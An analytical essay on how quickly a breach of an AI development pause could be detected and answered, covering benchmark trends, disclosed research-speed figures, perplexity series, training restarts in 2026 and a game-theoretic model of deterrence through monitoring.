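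None of these companies was hiding a breach, and each chose to publish something. A company that secretly broke a commitment could keep its model private indefinitely. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one model, Model 2, that outsiders would never have seen in a product because Anthropic kept it for internal use only.

Independent scores take even longer to appear. METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, about a month after the announcement. Epoch AI leaves a model out of its index until it has at least four benchmark scores, so a model that few people can test may stay out of the index long after people know it exists.

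### Papers, hiring and leaks

Research papers used to give rivals an early view of each other's methods. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) warned that outsiders would struggle to track the automation of research because companies would guard what they knew, as OpenAI had with its o1 model. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report fit that prediction. In the statement ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A company therefore has the most reason to withhold the details that would best reveal a breakout, even when it is keeping its commitments.

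Hiring is a weak signal because a developer that uses AI to double the output of its current staff can take on a new project without advertising for hundreds of engineers. A sudden fall in hiring might suggest automation, but it might equally reflect a shortage of money.

Stock-market filings are more reliable, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier in Amodei's essay "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A competitor that had taken the essay as a promise would have learned from the prospectus that it wasn't one. But a prospectus describes a company's plans in general terms and would rarely mention a particular training run.

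Leaks can come much sooner than any of these, and their timing depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has a 0.1% chance of talking in any month. The first leak then takes about two months on average. If only 50 people know, it takes about 20 months.

Small groups can keep secrets well. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for months only a tiny group at METR could see all the information behind its Frontier Risk Report. For one exercise, only one employee had full access, and for three weeks he hid what he knew in meetings with his manager. A breakout that needs a whole laboratory's computing power would be harder to confine to a few people.

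A leak rarely counts as trusted evidence by itself. The company can deny it, and a rival cannot easily tell a whistleblower from a disgruntled employee or someone repeating a rumour. Documents would help, especially if they contained dates and training records that others could check.

### When a faster trend stands out from the noise

Suppose developers do publish their scores. Models scatter around any trend, because some are unusually good for their date and because benchmarks measure imperfectly. Let σ be the standard deviation of that scatter and Δ the extra slope after an acceleration, in points per month. After *t* months, scores are on average Δ*t* above the old trend. If analysts wait until a score is two standard deviations above it, which happens by chance about once in 40 times, the statistical lag is

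*t* = 2σ/Δ

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has recently risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. (Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.) This example assumes a scatter of two points. If the rate of progress doubles, the extra slope is 1.25 points a month and the lag is 4/1.25 = 3.2 months. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the extra slope is 11.25 points a month and the lag is 11 days.

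The assumed scatter of two points is reasonable. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 imply measurement errors of about 0.9 to 1.5 points, and real differences between models add further scatter.

In a full pause, nobody expects the frontier to rise, so the violator's whole slope counts as extra. This makes the lag shorter, but the breakout window is also shorter. The table compares the two for a decisive lead of six months.

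| Speed-up factor | Lag if ordinary progress is allowed | Window | Lag in a full pause | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 10.7 months | 20 months | 2.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 | 3.2 months | 6 months | 1.6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 1.6 months | 3 months | 1.1 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 11 days | 20 days | 10 days | 18 days |

The lag is a little over half the window in every row. Four points of noise equal 3.2 months of ordinary progress, so a six-month lead exceeds the noise however fast it opens. But if a three-month lead is decisive, the window closes before the lead exceeds the noise, at any speed.

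Fast breakouts are thus easy to see if scores come out at once, but a delay in releasing them can make detection too late. If scores appear two months after a model is ready, the total lag at a factor of two, where ordinary progress is allowed, rises from 3.2 months to 5.2, which is still inside the six-month window. At a factor of ten, the lag rises from 11 days to 72, but the window closes after 20 days. The release delay accounts for 85% of that 72-day lag, and during those two months the violator gains another 20 months of ordinary progress.

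The formula also underestimates the lag because it assumes that analysts know the old trend exactly and always have a new model to test, whereas frontier models arrive weeks or months apart. Checking every new model also produces false alarms. If ten frontier models come out in a year with no change in the trend, the chance that at least one scores two or more standard deviations above it is about 21%.

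A general index could also understate the progress of a model built for research. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index, which is about a month's progress and less than the assumed scatter. thezvi guesses that the score understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give an internal research model a broad range of skills. If so, a company could make a large gain in the ability that matters most for a breakout while its index score barely rose.

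### Accelerations that outsiders noticed late

Past accelerations took much longer to establish than the formula predicts.

| Acceleration | When it began | Published evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier scores rise 90% faster | April 2024 | Epoch AI, probably no earlier than November 2025 | At least 19 months |
| METR's time horizon doubles faster | During 2024 | A tentative note in March 2025; a firmer estimate in January 2026 | 3 to 15 months; one to two years |
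| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast | October 2025 | At least 1.5 times, in a system card of September 2026; 1.9 times, in METR's report of November 2026 | 11 months; 13 months |

The first date is inferred from the data behind Epoch AI's finding, which include Gemini 3 Pro. Google released that model on 18 November 2025, so the analysis probably came out after that. If the index had been rising by about eight points a year and then rose by 15, the formula gives a lag of about seven months. The actual lag was about a year longer, probably because few models set new records, someone had to think of looking for a break, and careful analysts test whether a break still appears when the data are treated differently. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, one of which included only the main numbered releases of three companies.

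*METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, notes that METR's original report had already mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it. The estimate became firmer when METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. A government deciding in March 2025 whether to leave an agreement would have had a plausible sign of acceleration but almost no data to support it.

The Anthropic case shows how much detection depends on seeing the scores of unreleased models. At 1.9 times the ordinary pace, the formula gives a lag of 3.6 months, so the change could have been visible by early 2026 if outsiders had seen every score. But they saw scores mostly for public models, and the clearest jump came in April with Mythos. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell", because Mythos was a single data point and might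 reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

This caution was sensible given the evidence Todd had. Even in November, thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos had been a one-off step and that the rate of progress had not changed. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. The system card for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

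The doubling surprised well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If specialists in AI progress missed a doubling at a company that was not concealing it, a competitor's strategy department would probably have missed it too.

The result could still be partly an illusion. METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration. Parties to a commitment would need to agree on the baseline in advance; otherwise, a suspected violator could always propose a different one.

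### Tests that models outgrow

Even scores reported promptly and honestly stop being informative once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly everything in it. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so the trend line breaks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR's time horizon was meant to solve this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a person, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

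That scale also has an upper limit, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the excitement in February, when METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, suggested that the trend was speeding up. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 16 in about seven weeks. In May, METR could say only that the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

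Above such a ceiling, a developer advancing at twice the ordinary pace looks the same as one advancing at ten times that pace. In the formula, the measured Δ shrinks towards zero while σ grows, because a few hard tasks decide the score. The lag then includes the time to write new tasks, pay skilled people to attempt them, and retest older models for comparison. If new tasks take six months to prepare, which seems quite possible when each takes a person several days, a saturated test adds more delay than noise does in most rows of the table above.

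Combining benchmarks into an index helps, because new ones can be added as old ones saturate. But the index then depends on the quality of the hardest tests, which have had the least scrutiny. Epoch AI reported errors in about 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and in 40% of those in the fourth. It had to rescale the old scores. A correction like that can move the top of the trend after people have drawn conclusions from it.

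### What companies publish about their own speed

A company can know that its research has sped up before benchmarks show it. Its figures on research speed could therefore give the earliest public warning, if it publishes them and they are accurate.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

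The wording mattered because a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that, at that speed, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public learned this in November, more than two months later.

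METR's May review had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Outside reviewers with private access thus judged a company's public account of its research speed inadequate twice in one year. A competitor without that access would have had only the public account.

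Readers have to do more of the interpretation when a company reports a simpler statistic. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By 8 July, Kwa (2026) had inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. That is fast for public evidence, but some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the inference. It assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which a company does not show merely by using AI to write most of its code.

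On 17 September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure closer to what a rival would want to know, an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The August figure was between two and seven weeks old when published. Monthly updates could show a rapid shift towards automated research well before any resulting model reached the public.

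Claude's share of the work would not directly show how fast the research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic staff told METR that this assistance, rather than autonomous work, was the main source of the acceleration. The speedup could be smaller if Claude leads the easiest projects.

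Forecasts from the index vary just as widely. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research may be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures passes 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures, with February set at 1%, passes 50% in October 2026.

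Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and it decides what "leading" means. METR saw internal documents on autonomous research during its assessment, but that was a one-time review, not a regular audit of the index. A company trying to hide a breakout could classify more work as human-led, and outsiders would have no records to contradict it with. A rival could reasonably treat a sharp rise in the index as a warning, since a company gains little by exaggerating a breach, but a flat index would be much weaker evidence that nothing had changed.

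### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November, OpenAI published a measurement taken earlier in a model's development, called *log-perplexity* or cross-entropy loss. It is the average penalty a base model receives for failing to predict the next token, or piece of text, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

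| Log-perplexity | Model or capability, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning productively |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Expected to bring further abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

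Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on this and other measures, and cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Perplexity could reveal a breakout early because a developer can calculate it during pretraining, months before the product is finished. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of chips would miss. But the published series came much later. Its steepest improvement took place during 2026, and competitors saw the curve only in November.

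Observers also could not tell from a break in the curve what had caused it. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. But METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. Two developers could therefore have the same curve even if only one had broken a commitment restricting automated research.

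The measure would also miss a breakout through later training, since step-by-step reasoning does not lower perplexity. In November the software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored somewhat below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, despite the large improvement in OpenAI's base models. Anthropic may have a better base model or better later training, and outsiders cannot tell which without its perplexity figures. thezvi suspects that securities law will keep Anthropic from publishing them before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

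The scores may also become harder to interpret as they fall. Text is never perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects smaller improvements near the floor to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The same amount of measurement noise would then hide a larger advance.

Companies' scores are difficult to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which may favour models trained on similar code. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model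 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that future comparisons use new test sets and measure bits per byte, which adjusts for differences in tokens.

Both companies calculated their own scores. A developer that has the test text could train on it to raise its score without improving its model, or it could leave its strongest model out of the series. For a rival to rely on the figures, an outside evaluator would have to run the test on text the developer had never seen and check the computing records to confirm that no stronger model was left out.

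## Adding response time and testing whether the total fits

By the time a party trusts its evidence of a rival's breakout, part of the breakout window has passed, and the party still has to respond. After the first alarm, it must confirm the evidence, judge whether the breach matters, decide what to do, and then restart its own work or retaliate. The first two steps belong to the detection lag, and the last two make up the response time.

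Confirming an alarm doesn't have to be expensive. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which a company of its size can easily afford. But OpenAI was searching its own logs, while a rival would have to ask for access, which a violator would have a strong reason to delay. Judging a breach's significance is also slow if the agreement doesn't define how large a breach must be to matter, because analysts then have to decide this while the breakout continues.

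### Deciding and acting

People can respond quickly if they have decided in advance what to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own training runs. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is practical because staff can restart a run they paused by mistake. Abandoning an agreement with a rival is much harder to undo, so few governments or boards would accept a 30-minute rule for it.

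Treaties have usually built in a delay before a party can withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that START, the Soviet-American nuclear treaty, let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but only with six months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same clause, any state that obeyed it would take at least six months to respond. The 2026 measurements of AI acceleration give windows of two to five months for a six-month lead under a full pause, so the notice period alone would exceed the window.

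States sometimes act before a treaty's notice period ends. The United States suspended its obligations under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in February 2019, when it gave notice, and left six months later. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. But the American suspension came almost six years after Washington first raised its concerns about a Russian missile with Moscow, so the notice period was a small part of the total delay.

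Retaliation may be slower than a restart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty among states that would answer violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. These could hurt the violator over several years, but they are unlikely to stop a training run that needs only three more months. Companies have even fewer options. They can restart their own work, publicise the breach or go to court, and only restarting directly limits the rival's lead.

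### What the restarts of 2026 suggest

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 and started it again, which gives rough evidence about how long a restart takes.

| Work that stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning environments | April | About a month later | About a month |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July attack on Hugging Face | By 18 August | Two weeks |
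| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August | At least ten days |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Summer | Mostly by 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest | At least six weeks |

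These companies stopped to make their systems safer, not to answer a rival's breach, and restarted when they were satisfied, so most of each pause went into repairs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A company that feared losing a race could skip much of this work and restart within days, but it would be running models under conditions it had recently judged unsafe.

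A restart after a long pause could take longer than these cases suggest. OpenAI's chips and teams were still in place after 11 days, and smaller experiments had continued through its summer pause. In a pause of a year or more, a developer would probably give its staff other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign, begun in April, in which the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let teams return only once they had met strict criteria. Most had met them by early summer. Anthropic is doing something similar during its pretraining delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have already moved to safety and compliance work, that more than 100 other employees will follow, and that the company will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied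 with its security in January.

The September pause also shows how long a restart can stay out of public view. OpenAI "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had made no promise to competitors, so this was not a breach. But a competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought for 22 days that training was still on hold. At ten times the ordinary pace, a developer would gain a six-month lead over a paused rival in 18 days.

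One month is a reasonable guess for a company's response time, with two weeks to decide and two to restart. A government would probably need longer if it first had to persuade allies or had no direct control over its laboratories.

The violator's lead may keep growing even after the honest party restarts. If the violator moves at three times the ordinary pace and the honest party moves at the ordinary pace, the lead grows by two months of ordinary progress every month. The violator may also have better AI researchers by then, which would make its pace hard to match. A response therefore has to begin well before the window closes, unless the honest party can move as fast as the violator.

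### The cost of false alarms

A party could save time by responding to the first alarm, but most first alarms would be false. Suppose a party checks its rival every month, and the rival has a 1% chance of being in breach in any given month. The check raises an alarm in 90% of the months with a breach and in 5% of the months without one. (These inputs are illustrative.) Out of 10,000 months, 100 contain a breach and produce 90 true alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so after one alarm the chance of a breach is about 15%.

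A second alarm raises the chance that there is a breach to about 77%, because an alarm is 18 times as likely with a breach as without one. But the second alarm comes a month after the first, and a rival moving at twice the ordinary pace would make two more months of progress while the other side waits, a third of a six-month lead. Waiting would also miss some violators, since only 81% of breaches would set off both alarms. And if both alarms have the same cause, such as a faulty sensor, the chance of a breach is still close to 15%.

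If every alarm led to a restart, a false alarm would end an honest pause after only 20 months on average, with a 46% chance of ending it within the first year. If the parties waited for alarms in two consecutive months, false alarms would end a pause about once in 35 years. With a 12-month window, the added stability is clearly worth the extra month, but with a three-month window, a party that waits for the second alarm may not be able to respond in time.

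Suppose a party should respond once the probability of a breakout exceeds *C*/(*C* + *M*), where *C* is the harm of a mistaken restart and *M* is the harm of missing a real breakout. Responding to a single alarm then makes sense only if *M* is at least 5.5 times *C*, which some governments may well believe. Better checks would make the choice easier. If the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, one alarm would raise the probability of a breakout to 48%, without adding any delay.

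People who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore true ones. When five alarms in six are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all will usually be right. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems in training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Those reviewers were assessing their own company's work, but analysts who have wrongly suspected a rival several times could easily become just as dismissive.

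### Which detection channels pass

The next table applies the timeliness test to audits, intelligence and public evidence, assuming the response takes one month. The lags for the quickest weapons exposure and the Anthropic figure come from real cases. The other lags are illustrative and are derived in the three sections on measurement.

| Channel | Detection lag | Total | 12-month window | 6-month window | 3-month window | 1-month window |
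|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits: embedded evaluators who warn the rival directly | 0.9 months | 1.9 months | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Audits: quarterly inspections, each with a 50% chance of detection | 5 months | 6 months | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Intelligence: four independent signs, two months apart | 8 months | 9 months | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Intelligence: quickest exposure among past weapons programmes | At least 12 months | At least 13 months | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
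| Public evidence: scores published two months after a model is ready | 5.2 months | 6.2 months | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Public evidence: first published figure for Anthropic's acceleration | 11 months | 12 months | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only direct warnings from embedded evaluators pass with a three-month window. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies this window for a six-month lead under a full pause. Nothing passes with a one-month window, because the response alone takes a month. Two of the failures are very close. One is quarterly inspections, which take exactly six months in total, so halving the response time would let them pass with a six-month window.

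The 5.2-month lag for published scores assumes that progress doubles while ordinary progress continues. A faster breakout would be detectable sooner, but the two-month wait for publication and the one-month response would still fill a three-month window.

Fewer channels in the table pass when the response is slower. If the response takes six months, as under START's notice clause, every channel fails with a window of six months or less. With a 12-month window, embedded evaluators, quarterly inspections and promptly published scores still pass, but intelligence, with its eight-month lag, no longer does.

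No pair of rivals yet has the arrangement in the first row. Anthropic has embedded evaluators, but they have no duty to warn OpenAI of a breach, and the United States and China have no evaluators in each other's laboratories. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Each will also aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Both steps concern each company's own controls, and the White House did not say that auditors would report to competitors.

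### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In the table, a channel counts as useful only if its average lag fits inside the window. Gan's model of two countries suggests that a channel could deter a breakout even if it usually detects one too late. Gan also considers whether the two governments would be willing to pay for the monitoring.

The leader is six months ahead of the follower when both pause. If the follower then breaks out in secret, it advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. Absorption closes about 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month, so it helps a lot at first but less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

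If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, and it closed a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month by absorbing discoveries, the formula would be

catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

The leader keeps its lead if it restarts before the follower catches up. Gan writes this as

min(*D* + *l*, *R*) < catch-up time

Here *D* is the detection delay, *l* is the time needed to restart, and *R* is the time left in the agreed pause. The left side is the smaller of *D* + *l* and *R* because the leader will restart when the pause ends, even if it has detected nothing. In about the last four months of a 36-month pause, the scheduled restart comes before a breakout could succeed, so the leader would be safe without detection. Earlier in the pause, the condition is the timeliness test, with catch-up time as the breakout window.

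Catch-up time falls during the pause because computing power keeps doubling every six months, which in the model doubles research capacity every year.

| Month of the pause when the breakout begins | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

A government that judges its safety by its visible lead would believe it was as secure in month 24 as on the first day, even though it would have less than half as much time to respond.

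### Why a 32% chance of detection can deter

Whether the follower attempts a breakout depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country four possible payoffs. In the main example, a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and rivals share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do.

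| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

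If monitoring catches a country's breakout in time, the country ends up in a race and gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it would have got by escaping detection. Compared with continuing to cooperate, a successful breakout gains 0.7 and a failed one loses 1.5, so breaking out breaks even when the chance of being caught in time is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Above that, a government that cares only about its average payoff does better by pausing honestly.

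In the model, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), and it reaches the required level when

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*

Gan calls *ξ* the breakout temptation. It is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, which is 0.383. Here 2.2 is the gap between an unanswered breakout and a race, and 1.5 is the gap between a joint pause and a race. With a 12-month window, the model predicts deterrence as long as monitoring produces at least 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the average breakout would go undetected for about 31 months, far longer than the window.

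The earlier comparison looks more hopeful with the 32% threshold. The next table shows the chance that evidence arrives early enough for a one-month response. The inputs are again illustrative. Inspections are the same as before, and intelligence has the same chance of success every month, with a mean lag of 20 months.

| Channel | 12-month window | 6-month window | 3-month window | 1-month window |
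|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators who warn the rival directly | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Quarterly inspections | 91% | 63% | 25% | 0% |
| Intelligence | 42% | 22% | 10% | 0% |

Quarterly inspections narrowly fail with a six-month window on average lag, but they would catch enough breakouts in time to deter on Gan's payoffs. Intelligence alone could deter with a 12-month window, even though its average lag is 20 months. With a three-month window, only the embedded evaluators exceed 32%. The inspection figures assume a breakout starts at a random moment. A violator that started the day after an inspection would cut the six-month figure to 50% and the three-month figure to zero.

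If the chance of timely detection is at the 32% threshold, a country that breaks out still succeeds 68% of the time. Deterrence means only that a calculating government would not try. A government might try anyway because it overestimates its ability to hide, or because it values control more than its rival assumed. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 44% under the same formulas, and monitoring set for 32% would no longer deter.

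A cautious government would want more than deterrence on average, but in this example the monitoring required would outweigh the gain from cooperation. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10% with a 12-month window would require an *m* of 0.19 findings per month, which would lower each country's payoff by 5.2. Even if both countries used their entire gain from cooperation for monitoring, they would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time at the start of the pause.

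### When the monitoring stops being worth its cost

Each country accepts the agreement only if monitoring costs no more than the country gains by avoiding a race. With a gain of 1.5 and a unit cost of 27, *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. An agreement is *supportable* if this maximum rate is enough to deter a breakout, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

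By month 24, effective deterrence would cost 1.8, reducing each country's payoff from cooperating to 0.7. Since each would get 1.0 from racing, neither government would want to pay for the monitoring, even though it would still work.

These results assume an immediate restart. The last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two, so each month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months. The cost of monitoring has an even larger effect. At half the cost, the agreement is supportable until month 31.8, and at twice the cost, it is never supportable. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last supportable date is month 10.9.

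Countries that are closer in strength have less time. Gan keeps the follower six months behind the leader and varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries and how much from its own research.

| Share of progress absorbed from the leader | Follower's own research pace relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last supportable month |
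|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6 months | Never |
| None | 1 | 4.4 months | Never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with such a follower would be supportable only if the leader started at least 11.6 months ahead. If the follower had a quarter of the leader's computing power and absorbed none of its discoveries, a lead of 4.9 months would be enough. If the countries have equal computing power and equal capability, an agreement is possible only if no lead shorter than 6.89 months is decisive.

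The last supportable date also depends on how each country expects to fare in a race. If the leader expects 55% of control and the follower 45%, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to break out. The date then falls to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader expects 60%. A leader that boasts about its chances of winning may therefore make an agreement harder to sustain.

### Testing the model

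The month 18.9 date depends heavily on invented payoffs. Gan acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the risks in the payoffs are milder than those in the scenario behind the model. In that scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 36-month joint pause lowers the chance to 2.3%.

With those risks, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible at first. A restart would turn one country's breakout into a race so dangerous that the leader would be better off staying paused and losing its position. The follower could work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race more survivable. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

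Lower risks do not solve the problem, because they make avoiding a race worth less. If the chance of catastrophe on the leader's full-speed path is 25% instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the agreement is supportable for only about three days at the baseline cost and 5.3 months at half that cost. The 18.9-month result comes from a middle case, in which a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that the threat to restart loses credibility. In the main example, with everything else unchanged, the threat fails once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. This is a serious problem for any commitment that relies on a threat to restart, because the people most eager for a pause are often those who think a race would be fatal.

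Being overtaken also counts as a defeat in the model, although under the model's own calibration the leader still finishes first after doing nothing for the full 36 months. A follower that breaks out on the first day passes the leader's frozen models after a year, but then has no more discoveries to absorb and must rely on its own much slower research. The leader restarts with eight times its initial research capacity and reaches the final milestone in month 39.6. The shrinking window is therefore urgent only if the follower could do something decisive while temporarily ahead, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

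ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, which supports Gan's assumption of six. The article estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American work closely, so access to that work is worth about seven months. In Gan's calibration, a follower cut off from the leader's work would fall another seven months behind in less than nine months. If ChinaTalk's figure reflects several years of borrowing, Chinese laboratories depend on American discoveries less than Gan assumes. The true case would then be closer to the middle rows of the table above, with a shorter catch-up time and an agreement that lasts months instead of a year and a half. ChinaTalk draws a more reassuring conclusion about slowing down, but it mainly considers American restraint without an agreement,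 in which American laboratories keep advancing.

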